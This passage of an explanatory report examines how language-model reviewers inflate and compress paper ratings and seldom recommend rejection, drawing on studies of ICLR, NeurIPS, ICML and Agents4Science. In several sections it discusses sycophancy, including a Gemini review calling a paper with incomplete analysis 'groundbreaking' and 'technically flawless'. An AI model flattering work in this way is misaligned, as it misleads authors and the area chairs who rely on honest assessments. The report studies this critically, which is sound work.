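# Score inflation and reluctance to reject in language-model reviewers

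## Review scores, human reviewers and reviewing by language model

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it. The leading venues in machine learning are annual conferences, and most of the evidence on language models as reviewers comes from three of them: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. The number of qualified reviewers is harder to increase, and many reviewers now do part or all of the work with a large language model (LLM), a program such as ChatGPT that writes text in response to instructions.

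A language model will produce a review and a rating for any paper. Many models rate the same papers higher than human reviewers do (score inflation). Their ratings also often vary less with the paper's quality (score compression), and they seldom recommend rejection (reluctance to reject). These faults can occur separately and cause different kinds of harm.

### From reviews to a decision

A paper at these conferences typically receives three or four reviews (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, 2026). Each review combines written comments, sub-scores for particular aspects of the paper, and an overall rating. At NeurIPS, reviewers write a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, and limitations, and they rate their confidence from 1 to 5 (NeurIPS, *2025 Reviewer Guidelines*, 2025). ICLR 2026 required reviewers to recommend acceptance or rejection in their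 written comments and asked for one or two key reasons.

The sub-scores influence the overall rating but do not determine it. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analysed 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, where reviewers grade soundness, presentation and contribution. Contribution accounted for 47% of the sub-scores' power to predict the overall rating. One more point on a sub-score went with a rise of about 0.4 in the overall rating when the other sub-scores were 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4, so reviewers were not simply adding up the grades.

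After the reviews are submitted, the authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper and may change their ratings. An area chair, a researcher who handles a batch of submissions, then weighs the reviews against the authors' reply and writes a "meta-review" with a recommendation. At ICLR, senior area chairs are responsible for calibrating decisions across area chairs and settling borderline papers, consulting the program chairs on the hardest ones.

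Acceptance decisions are not supposed to rest on average scores alone. In NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025), the organisers told area chairs not to focus too much on the scores and to read the comments carefully. Area chairs who wanted to overrule a unanimous panel had to justify the decision to the standard of a full review. Still, scores and decisions mostly agree. The program chairs reported in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) that accepted papers were generally consistent with reviewers' impressions. They accepted 5,290 of 21,575 main-track papers, or 24.52%.

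The acceptance threshold, meaning the score at or above which a paper gets in, is only approximate and varies by topic. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) covers 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 and finds acceptance rates from 18.3% to 46.0% across 146 topics. Even among 2026 papers scoring about 5.0, the median gap in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points.

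Rejection is the normal outcome, but the rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) gave its acceptance rate as 27.4%, or 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, including papers that authors withdrew and papers that the organisers removed for breaking rules. Of the 13,763 papers that reached an accept or reject decision, 39% were accepted. Researchers studying whether a model rejects too few papers have to specify which of these rates they mean.

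### The rating scales

| Venue | Permitted overall ratings | Sub-scores (each 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 and 2025 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 | soundness, presentation, contribution |
| ICLR 2026 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | soundness, presentation, contribution |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | quality, clarity, significance, originality |

*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) records the change in ICLR's scale, which is easy to overlook because both versions end at 10. On the older scale, 5 meant marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 marginally above it, so the smallest step was also the most important. The 2026 scale has even steps of two points. NeurIPS 2025 used grades from 1 (strong reject) through 3 (borderline reject) and 4 (borderline accept) to 6 (strong accept), and asked reviewers to use the two borderline grades sparingly. Because a 6 was a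 lukewarm rating at ICLR 2025 but the highest possible one at NeurIPS 2025, a result such as "one point higher than humans" cannot be interpreted without knowing the scale.

Human ratings also cluster. At ICLR 2025, reviewers gave a 5 or a 6 in 59% of 42,571 reviews and a 10 in only 0.4%, with a mean of about 5.2, based on the counts in *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026). Score compression in language-model reviews therefore has to be measured against this human spread rather than against an even use of the scale.

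Much of the research uses ICLR because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, whereas the public record at NeurIPS and ICML consists largely of accepted papers. But ICLR's public ratings come from different stages of review depending on the year. For 2024 and 2025 they are the final ratings, because the reviewing website overwrites the originals, as Sharma and colleagues point out. For 2026 they are the ratings from before the authors replied. ICLR reset every score to its earlier state and assigned new area chairs after someone exploited a security flaw to leak reviewers' identities and reports of threats and collusion followed.

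### Human reviewers as a noisy standard

Most studies judge a model by how closely it matches human reviewers, so it matters how closely human reviewers match each other. In a consistency experiment at NeurIPS 2021, two separate committees reviewed the same papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as very noisy, with a paper's outcome depending a good deal on which reviewers it drew.

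Later data suggest how this happens. Kitch and Shah took the ICLR 2026 ratings and applied a simplified rule that accepts the 29% of papers with the highest mean ratings. If one randomly chosen reviewer's rating had been one level different, the decision would have flipped for about 30% of submissions. Reviewers also differ in how they turn the same sub-scores into an overall rating. If everyone had used the community's typical conversion, nearly 16% of decisions would have changed. Both estimates leave out area chairs, whose job includes catching such accidents, so the real process is probably somewhat steadier.

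Kitch and Shah also measured this inconsistency on ICLR 2024 papers, by fitting the best rule under which a higher sub-score never lowers the overall rating. Human ratings departed from the rule with a mean squared error of 1.25, or a typical miss of about 1.1 points on the 1-to-10 scale. For reviews by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the error was 0.32. GPT-4o's ratings were therefore more consistent with its sub-scores, but this is not evidence that they were more accurate, because a reviewer can apply the same rule every time to sub-scores that are wrong.

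Low agreement between a model and a human panel is weak evidence against the model on its own, because a second human panel would also disagree with the first. Noise explains inflation much less well, because random errors raise some ratings and lower others, and largely cancel over thousands of papers. A steady gap between a model's average rating and the human average therefore needs another explanation.

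### Generated and assisted reviews

A *generated review* is one that a language model produced, including the rating, without a human revising it. An *assisted review* comes from a human who used a model for some or all of the text and could still change the rating. The two differ in who decided the rating, which an outsider cannot see. Software for detecting machine-written text examines the comments, which don't show whether the reviewer chose a rating of 4 themselves or copied it from the model.

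This is the main difficulty with the best-known figure on the subject. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, November 2025) reported that 15,899 reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated and that over half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. Pangram sells the detector that produced these labels. Baumann and colleagues later used the same labels for their set of 75,800 reviews.

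The detector seems good at recognising text written without a model. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, ran it on 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier, and it flagged none of them. It is much worse at distinguishing degrees of model involvement. Saha and colleagues had models expand the key points of a human review into full prose, roughly quadrupling their length. On their harder test set, the detector labelled 92.6% of the results "AI" and only 5.8% "mixed". It also labelled as "AI" 3.1% of human-written reviews that a model had only polished. The 21% therefore probably includes many model-assisted reviews in which a person supplied the judgement. Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, tested 18 detection methods and also found individual reviews hard to classify.

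Sharma and colleagues compared the vocabulary of each review with typical human and model vocabulary. They estimated that 26.65% of reviews in the latest ICLR they studied contained a substantial share of model text, which they defined as more than 15%. This figure combines light and heavy use, so it does not measure the same thing as Pangram's 21%.

The most direct evidence on assisted reviewing comes from ICML 2026, whose organisers randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned LLMs, while the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. In a later survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. Of the permissive group, 36.5% reported at least one use that their policy forbade.

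The policies made almost no difference to scores. On a scale from 1 to 6, papers that the organisers switched to the ban averaged 3.31 and those left under the permissive policy averaged 3.32. This doesn't show that generated reviews are harmless, because the experiment compared policies and not kinds of review. Among the randomised reviewers, Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. Because that gap is only 13 percentage points, an effect confined to the reviews that changed category would appear in the comparison at about an eighth of its true size. The confidence interval for the difference in scores is roughly 0.07 either way, which is consistent with an effect of half a point on each such review.

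AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, openly gave authors fully generated reviews alongside the human ones. Baumann and colleagues report that respondents to a large survey preferred the generated reviews on six of nine criteria, including the identification of technical errors, but found them more prone to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. A model may provide useful comments without giving a reliable rating.

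### Preference training

The usual suspected cause of lenient ratings is *preference training*, a late stage in a language model's development. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, which gives it knowledge but does little to make it helpful. Developers then collect pairs of answers to the same request, and people or a model of people's preferences judge which answer is better. Preference training adjusts the language model so that it produces more answers of the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually build a separate model that predicts the preferences and train the language model to produce answers that score well with it. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they train the language model on the pairs themselves. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them or flatter them, the training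 may also reward *sycophancy*, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. Emi suggested that sycophancy could explain why reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores at ICLR 2026, but he did not test the idea.

### A simple model of a score

To keep the different faults apart, it helps to write a reviewer's score as

score = *a* + *b* × quality + noise,

where the venue accepts a paper if its score is at or above a threshold *t*. Suppose we measure quality so that the average submission sits at zero. Then *a* is the score that the reviewer gives an average paper, *b* is the number of points by which the score rises for each unit of quality, and the noise is everything unrelated to quality, such as taste, fatigue or luck.

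**Inflation raises *a*.** If every reviewer's *a* rises by one point and the venue raises *t* by one point, the same papers get in. Inflation does harm when *t* stays the same, or when only some reviewers inflate their scores, so that a paper benefits from being assigned one of them.

**Compression lowers *b*.** When the same reviewer scores two papers that differ by one unit of quality, the scores differ by *b* on average, and *a* cancels out. If *b* shrinks while the noise does not, chance more often decides which paper scores higher. *Discriminating power*, or how well scores separate good papers from bad ones whatever the threshold, therefore depends on *b* relative to the noise. A reviewer with half the *b* and half the noise would in principle discriminate just as well, but on a form with six permitted ratings, small differences round to the same number.

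**Reluctance to reject means that *t* is low relative to the scores given.** Suppose a model gives the average paper a 7 and scores nearly all papers between 6 and 8. With the same scores, it rejects almost nothing if *t* is 6 and most submissions if *t* is 7.5.

All this assumes that the reviewer observes the paper's quality. A reviewer who misses a broken proof scores the paper as if the proof were sound. In the data this may look like a low *b* or a lot of noise, but adjusting *a*, *b* or *t* can't correct it, because the score contains no information about the flaw.

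Researchers cannot observe a paper's quality directly, so they substitute human ratings, acceptance decisions or flaws they planted themselves, and the choice affects the result. Noise in human ratings makes a model's estimated *b* too low. Averaging several human reviews of each paper reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

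## Score inflation: how far model ratings exceed human ratings

To measure score inflation, researchers need a model's rating and a human rating of the same paper on the same scale. Inflation is the model's rating minus the human rating, averaged over the papers. In terms of the simple model of a score, that average is

inflation = (model's *a* − humans' *a*) + (model's *b* − humans' *b*) × average quality + (model's average noise − humans' average noise).

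Only the difference in *a* is generosity in the ordinary sense. In a representative sample of submissions, the other terms drop out because average quality is zero and the noise cancels. If the papers were selected by quality or score, those terms remain and can make a model look generous or harsh when it is neither.

Estimates of inflation differ widely. At ICLR, reviews that a model wrote or helped to write average at most a few tenths of a point above human reviews. When researchers ran models themselves, some rated papers two or three points higher than human reviewers did, while others gave similar or lower ratings.

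### Paired reviews at ICLR

The cleanest comparison comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which used about 9,000 ICLR 2026 papers that had each received one review that Pangram's detector classed as fully human and one it classed as fully generated. The generated reviews averaged 4.43 and the human reviews 4.13 on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale. Because both reviews judge the same paper, the gap can't come from differences in paper quality.

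In their abstract, Abdulhai and colleagues call this gap "a full point", but the averages in their results differ by only 0.30. They also describe the generated scores as 10% higher, in the results and on their project page, although 0.30 is about 7% of 4.13. Ratings at ICLR 2026 go up in steps of two, so a gap of 0.30 would result if 15% of generated reviews rated the paper one step higher than a human would have and the rest gave the same rating.

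With this many pairs, chance is not a plausible explanation. Even if the within-pair differences had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average would be about 0.03. It is less clear which papers the result covers. Abdulhai and colleagues say in their methods section that they chose papers because each had one review of each kind, but in a figure caption they say it was because the reviews were all about LLMs. If the caption is right, the result may not hold for other topics.

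The gap is about the same without pairing. Across all ICLR 2026 reviews, fully human ones averaged roughly 4.1 and fully generated ones 4.4, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi found that papers with more AI-written text received lower scores, so the unpaired gap could have differed from the paired one if generated reviews were spread unevenly across such papers.

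Emi took the higher scores as evidence that reviewers had let the model judge the paper as well as write the review. He argued that if they had used a model only to phrase their own opinions, the average scores should have been equal. That follows only if reviewers who use models are otherwise as strict as those who don't. Comparing reviews of the same paper can't establish this, because the reviewers still differ. A hurried or inexperienced reviewer might be more likely to generate a review and also more hesitant to give a low rating.

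Another weakness probably makes the measured gap too small. Saha and colleagues' tests showed that the detector often also labels a review "generated" when a model expanded a person's notes, and the rating in such a review may be the person's own. If half of the "generated" ratings came from people who rate like everyone else, the gap for the ratings that models chose would be about 0.6. Nobody knows the real share, or which models the reviewers used, so 0.30 is an average over an unknown mixture of lenient and strict models.

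In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) compared reviews written with a language model's help to human reviews. They ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on the 28,028 reviews of ICLR 2024 and estimated that at least 15.8% were assisted. Among the 3,357 submissions with at least one assisted review and two human ones, assisted reviews scored 0.14 points higher on ICLR's older 1-to-10 scale (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). When an assisted and a human review of the same paper gave different scores, the assisted score was higher slightly more than half the time (53.4%).

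The gap may be wider on weak papers. To check this, Russo Latona and colleagues used one human review to gauge each paper's quality and compared the assisted review with a different human review. Using the same human review for both would exaggerate the gap on low-rated papers, because a rating of 1 is partly bad luck and almost any second review would be higher. When the review used to gauge quality had a rating of 1, assisted reviews averaged 0.45 points higher than the other human reviews, with a wide interval of 0.13 to 0.78.

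Even slight inflation can matter when only some papers benefit from it. Russo Latona and colleagues matched each submission that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a submission on a similar subject that had only human reviews. The two papers had the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores were the same. Papers with an assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 percentage points, and 73.6% of those with only human reviews were accepted.

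These effects look large if higher ratings caused them, since raising one of four ratings by 0.14 moves a paper's average by only 0.035. The reported p-value of 0.024 implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points for the overall effect, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate. Assisted reviews might also help a paper by being longer or more persuasive to an area chair, but the study can't separate these influences from the effect of the rating.

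### Ratings from open-weight models

Model ratings often exceed human ratings by much more when researchers give the papers to a model themselves, which ensures that the ratings are the model's own.

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, gave nine open-weight models the full text of papers, most of them from ICLR and NeurIPS between 2017 and 2023. The models' average ratings ranged from 7.56 to 8.98 out of 10, and Akella and colleagues concluded that models overrate papers by 3 to 5 points.

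Average inflation was at or below the bottom of that range, judging by the mean absolute errors in the same study. The mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between model and human ratings, whether the model rated higher or lower. Average inflation can't exceed it, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel when inflation is averaged but not when absolute errors are. The error, and therefore the upper limit on average inflation, ranged from 2.13 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to 3.38 for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and was below 3 for four of the nine models. Inflation at those limits would still be large on a ten-point scale.

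The models' scores differed from human scores by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on average for papers that humans rated 3 or less, but by only 0.55 to 1.02 for papers rated 7 or more. Akella and colleagues attribute the larger errors to sycophancy, which they think leaves models unable or unwilling to give low scores. But a program that answered "8" for every paper would produce much the same pattern, missing by at least 5 points in the lowest group and at most 2 in the highest. The study also sorted papers by the same human scores that it used as the standard, so some of the error in the lowest group comes from papers whose human reviewers were unusually harsh.

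Giving the models more information about the paper didn't reliably reduce their error. Akella and colleagues also asked five of the models to rate the idea behind each paper from its title, keywords and abstract. With the full text, the error of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B fell from 3.50 to 3.09 points, but that of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rose from 2.84 to 3.38. The models' stated confidence with the full text was nearly always between 7 and 10 out of 10, whether the rating was close to the human one or several points above it, so it didn't help identify inflated ratings.

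Part of the gap may come from the rating scale. The prompt asked for a number from 1 to 10 without defining the numbers, while conference reviewers use a form that defines them. An 8 from a model and a 6 from a reviewer may therefore both mean that the paper is decent.

Akella and colleagues added score descriptions to the prompt (6 to 7 for solid work, 8 for the top 10%) and told the models that most papers should score between 4 and 7. The mean absolute error fell from 1.88 to 1.13 for gpt-oss-120b on 339 papers, and from 2.78 to 1.85 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking on 976 papers. Both errors fell by at least a third without any change to the models themselves. But we can't credit the descriptions alone, because the prompt also gave away part of the answer by stating where most scores should fall, and the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort at the same time.

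The models came out years after most of these papers, so their training data may include some of the papers, along with signs of how well they were received. A model could then rate a famous paper higher than it would from the text alone.

### Models that match human reviewers or rate lower

Score inflation depends on the model. Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system as the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models reviewed all 253 complete submissions, using the same prompt and the NeurIPS 2025 scale, which runs from 1 to 6. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4, and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

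On that scale, GPT-5's average score was a fairly clear rejection, and Gemini's was slightly above a borderline accept (4). At most one of the three averages can match what human reviewers would have given, so a claim about how generously "LLMs" score papers means little without the model's name.

We can't conclude from the average that GPT-5 was too harsh. No human reviewed most of these papers, and many were probably weak, since an automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in more than half of them. The organisers had tuned the instructions on ICLR papers from 2022 and 2025 to get a high correlation between model and human scores. Adding two points to every rating doesn't change the correlation, so this tuning could not have corrected a model that rated all papers too generously.

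Gemini's written comments were sometimes as generous as its scores. Bianchi and colleagues quote a review in which it called a paper on human-like text generation "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human reviewer of the same paper complained that the analysis of the datasets was incomplete, and suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the favourable results. Bianchi and colleagues give this as an example of sycophancy, which they found especially in Gemini's reviews, but they don't say how often it occurred.

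About 36% of the submissions to Agents4Science were on subjects other than AI, including mathematics, physics, biology and economics. This makes it the broadest of these comparisons, but its organisers report scores only for all fields together, so its results don't show whether models inflate scores more or less outside machine learning.

A study of newer models found the same order of companies at the top. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) selected 300 ICLR 2026 papers matched by topic: 100 rejected papers, 100 posters and 100 orals (the few accepted papers presented as talks). GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each reviewed every paper once. The prompt listed ICLR's permitted ratings and described each one, so the models and human reviewers used the same scale. The table gives the median ratings.

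| ICLR 2026 decision | Human reviewers | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Ratings from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly from those of human reviewers on rejected papers or posters, but both models rated orals significantly lower than the humans did. Gemini rated all three groups significantly higher than the humans did. It gave an 8 ("accept, good paper" on the form) to 16 of the 100 rejected papers, while the other two models gave none of them an 8.

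The medians make the differences look more precise than they are. Each paper's human rating is an average across its reviewers and can fall anywhere on the scale, but a model had to pick one of six even numbers. If human reviewers rated a poster 5.33 on average, the closest rating a model could give was 6. A non-significant difference also doesn't prove that the ratings are equal, though with 100 papers in each group, the test would probably have detected a gap as large as Gemini's.

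Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez split their sample equally between orals, posters and rejected papers, but the 13,718 papers they drew it from were 1.6% orals, 37% posters and 61% rejected papers. In that mix, the strictness of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 towards orals would barely affect their averages, which should come out close to the human average.

### Revised papers, revised scores and selected samples

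Even with the right scale, a model and a human may have judged different versions of a paper. Authors revise their papers in response to reviews and, if accepted, submit a final "camera-ready" version. If researchers compare a model's rating of that version with human ratings of the original submission, the model's rating may be higher because the paper has improved.

This may have happened in the study of 300 papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez removed decision information from the PDFs before the models read them, which suggests that at least the accepted papers were final versions. The public ratings for ICLR 2026 date from before the authors replied. Gemini may therefore have rated posters and orals higher than the human reviewers did partly because the papers had improved. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 would have read the improved versions too, so they might have looked stricter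 if they had rated the original drafts. The rejected papers have no camera-ready versions, though they may include revisions from the discussion period, so it is harder to attribute Gemini's two-point excess on those papers to improvements.

The public ratings from ICLR 2024 and 2025 are the final ones, which reviewers could change after reading the authors' reply. A model that reads only the submission never sees that reply. If human reviewers mostly raise their ratings after it, a comparison with the final ratings hides some of the model's inflation. Discussion can also bring a paper's ratings closer together, so the 0.14-point gap that Russo Latona and colleagues found at ICLR 2024 may have been larger before the reviewers read each other's scores.

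Selection is the most misleading of these problems, because it can produce a gap between two equally generous reviewers. At Agents4Science, humans reviewed only the 79 papers whose three model ratings averaged 4.0 or more. On those papers, the mean absolute difference from the human score was 0.91 for GPT-5, 1.09 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a high model rating is partly due to chance, so a human rating of the same paper will tend to be lower even if the human is just as generous.

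Suppose that model and human ratings both average 3, have the same spread, and correlate at 0.5. Human ratings of the papers that the models rated 4.5 will then average 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. The models appear to be 0.75 points too generous on these papers, although their average rating over all submissions is the same as the human average.

Gemini's figure is especially vulnerable to this selection effect. A 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the other models were enough to send a paper to a human reviewer, so Gemini's most excessive ratings had a good chance of entering the comparison. But selection can't explain the whole difference. Gemini averaged 4.23 over all submissions and could not go above 6, so selection could have raised its average by at most 1.77 points. If nearly all its differences from human reviewers were overestimates, and the selected papers were no worse than the rest,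 about one point or more of the 2.73-point difference would remain in a representative sample.

Selecting papers by the conference's decision has the opposite effect. Papers become orals largely because their human reviewers rated them highly, and some of those ratings were high by luck. A second human panel would probably rate the same papers lower, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did, so the two models' lower ratings are weak evidence that they undervalue excellent work. We would expect a second panel to rate rejected papers slightly higher than the first did. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not rate them higher, which suggests that the models are, if anything, a little strict. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated even the orals higher than their human reviewers did, although selection should have made its ratings lower than theirs.

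## Score compression: ratings that barely vary with quality

An average rating shows how generous a reviewer is, but not whether the reviewer gives better papers higher ratings. In the simple model of a score, that depends on the slope *b*. A reviewer with a flatter slope than human reviewers compresses the scale, whether the ratings centre on 3, 5 or 8.

Score inflation and score compression can occur separately. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more generous than GPT-5.4, but the two models' median ratings rose by the same amount from rejected papers to orals. A reviewer who gave every ICLR 2025 paper a 5 would have an average close to the human one, but the ratings would not vary with quality at all.

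Many studies report the spread of ratings instead of the slope, because measuring the spread doesn't require any measure of quality. The two can diverge:

variance of ratings = *b*² × variance of quality + variance of noise.

A narrow spread puts a ceiling on the slope, but a wide spread may be mostly noise.

### A held-out review as a measure of quality

Sharma and colleagues compared slopes using the ratings from ICLR 2024 and 2025. Like Russo Latona and colleagues, they set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a stand-in for the paper's quality. They grouped the papers by the rating in that review (3 or less, 5, 6, and 8 or more), then averaged the ratings from the remaining human reviews and from the assisted reviews separately within each group.

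One review is a noisy measure of quality, so this method makes every kind of reviewer look less sensitive to quality. The comparison is still fair because the noise flattens both slopes in the same proportion. Suppose papers rated one point higher in the held-out review are better by *k* units of quality on average. Other human ratings then rise by *k* times the human slope and assisted ratings by *k* times the assisted slope, so the ratio between the two increases doesn't depend on *k*.

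Scores in the assisted reviews rose less with paper quality than scores in the human reviews. In the weakest group of papers, assisted reviews averaged 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews, but the gap shrank to almost nothing for medium and strong papers. Among accepted papers written with little or no help from a model, assisted reviews were slightly lower, by 0.05 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.09). This is mild compression with some inflation, since the assisted reviews raised scores for weak papers much more than they lowered them for strong ones.

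The extra leniency towards weak papers also appears when ratings are compared with final decisions. Sharma and colleagues counted a rating above 5 as a vote to accept. Human reviews matched the conference's decision 77.7% of the time and assisted reviews 73.8%. When the held-out rating was 3, the rates were 80.8% and 73.5%, but when it was 8 they were nearly equal. Among papers with a held-out rating of 5, 91.6% of the assisted reviews that didn't match the decision had favoured a paper the conference rejected. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may give human reviews more weight. The same figures could arise if area chairs weighed all reviews equally and assisted reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers.

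### GPT-4o's own ratings

To find out how a model rates papers when it isn't told to be strict or lenient, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers using the conference's guidelines and rating scale. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data probably included the original reviews.

GPT-4o's average rating was between 6 and 7 for both weak and strong papers. Its sub-scores for soundness, presentation and contribution hardly rose with quality either, and its stated confidence was about 4 out of 5 for every paper.

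Sharma and colleagues write that GPT-4o gave ratings almost exclusively between 6 and 7, but its individual ratings probably varied more than that, even if little of the variation followed quality. Their figure plots averages, and the scale in the prompt did not include 7, so an average of 6.5 could come from three 6s and an 8.

GPT-4o's ratings probably did rise somewhat with paper quality. For papers written with little or no model help, it rated a sample of all submissions 1.62 points above the human average, but a sample of accepted papers only 0.71 points above it. Human ratings of such papers averaged 5.12 overall and 6.47 among accepted papers, across both years. If those averages hold for the samples, GPT-4o rated the accepted papers about 0.44 points higher than the sample of all submissions, while human reviewers rated them 1.35 points higher. GPT-4o's increase would then be about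 a third of the human one. The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because some papers were accepted partly because their human ratings happened to be high, which inflates the human increase.

People who use a model seem to correct much of this. Assisted reviews rated papers only about a quarter of a point higher than human reviews of the same papers did, and their ratings followed quality much better than GPT-4o's did. Reviewers may have lowered the model's rating, asked it to be more critical, or used it only to write up their own judgement. The data can't show which they did, or how many used GPT-4o.

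### Apparent favouritism towards model-written papers

Score compression can look like a different bias. In a regression that adjusted for research area, model-assisted reviews scored papers written with substantial model help 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, and other papers 0.25 points higher. The 0.38-point difference (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.53) suggests that models favour text written by models.

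Model-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest quality group and 2.2% of the strongest. A reviewer that scores all weak papers more generously will also favor, on average, any category with a larger share of them, such as model-assisted papers.

When Sharma and colleagues compared assisted and human reviews of the same paper, across 10,945 papers, the extra points that assisted reviews gave model-assisted papers fell from 0.38 to 0.096 (p = 0.058). Most of the original gap therefore probably came from differences between the papers that received each kind of review. Compression alone predicts a gap about as large as the one that remains. Of the papers they could sort by quality, 52% of the model-assisted ones were in the weakest group, compared with 28% of the others. If assisted reviews add 0.45 points to weak papers and nothing to the rest, model-assisted papers should gain an extra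 0.24 × 0.45, or about 0.11 points.

Within each quality group, the same-paper comparison found no significant favouritism. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the groups contained only 29 to 173 model-assisted papers. Regressions that compared different papers within a group still found that model-assisted papers of middling quality scored about 0.5 points higher.

GPT-4o's reviews showed an even larger apparent bias toward model-assisted papers. Its scores exceeded the human average by 2.25 points on those papers and by 1.62 on the others, a difference of 0.63 that did not appear among accepted papers. This too is explained by scores that vary less with quality. Human reviewers rated model-assisted papers 0.97 points lower than the rest. A reviewer whose scores varied a third as much with quality would rate them only 0.32 points lower, and so would appear to favour them by 0.65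 points without preferring model-written text.

### Narrow ratings at or below the human average

GPT-4o both inflated and compressed its ratings. Ratings from three other models from OpenAI and Google show that compression also occurs without inflation. In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025) had these models rate 400 papers from 1 to 10. The sample contained 25 accepted and 25 rejected papers from each year of ICLR and NeurIPS from 2021 to 2024. The last column of the table shows how many of these eight conference years had significantly different ratings for accepted and rejected papers.

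| Reviewer | ICLR mean (standard deviation) | NeurIPS mean (standard deviation) | Years with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 5.70 (1.33) | 5.42 (0.97) | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.53 (0.83) | 5.50 (0.83) | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.38 (0.87) | 4.87 (1.17) | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.50 (1.11) | 4.88 (1.01) | 2 |

On ICLR papers, all three models' scores varied less than the human scores, and none had a higher average. The two Gemini models averaged more than a point lower than the human reviewers. Part of that gap may come from the prompt, which told the models to apply the conference's usual acceptance rate to a sample in which half the papers had been accepted.

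The NeurIPS results are less clear, since both Gemini models' ratings varied at least as much as the human scores. But each human score is an average over several reviewers, which cancels some of their noise. Individual reviewers' ratings would vary more, so the models' ratings were narrower by comparison than the table shows.

The last column makes the models look worse than they were. Each test compared only 25 papers with 25 others, so it could easily miss a real difference. The human scores also had an unfair advantage, because the conferences used them to make the decisions. Even so, the test statistics imply an AUC of only 57% to 63% for the models, against 87% for the human scores. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper outscores a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half, and 50% is chance.

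### Different distributions from different models and prompts

The distribution of ratings varies greatly between models. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had five models review 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, 100 from each conference in each year from 2021 to 2025. One of the five, OpenReviewer, is a small model trained on real conference reviews.

The means and standard deviations below are calculated from the distributions that Żurawicki and colleagues published for the longer of their two prompts. They are approximate because the distributions combine several rating scales, including NeurIPS 2025's 1-to-6 scale. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between reviewers, on ICLR papers for the human reviewers alone and then with each model added to the panel. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by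 chance.

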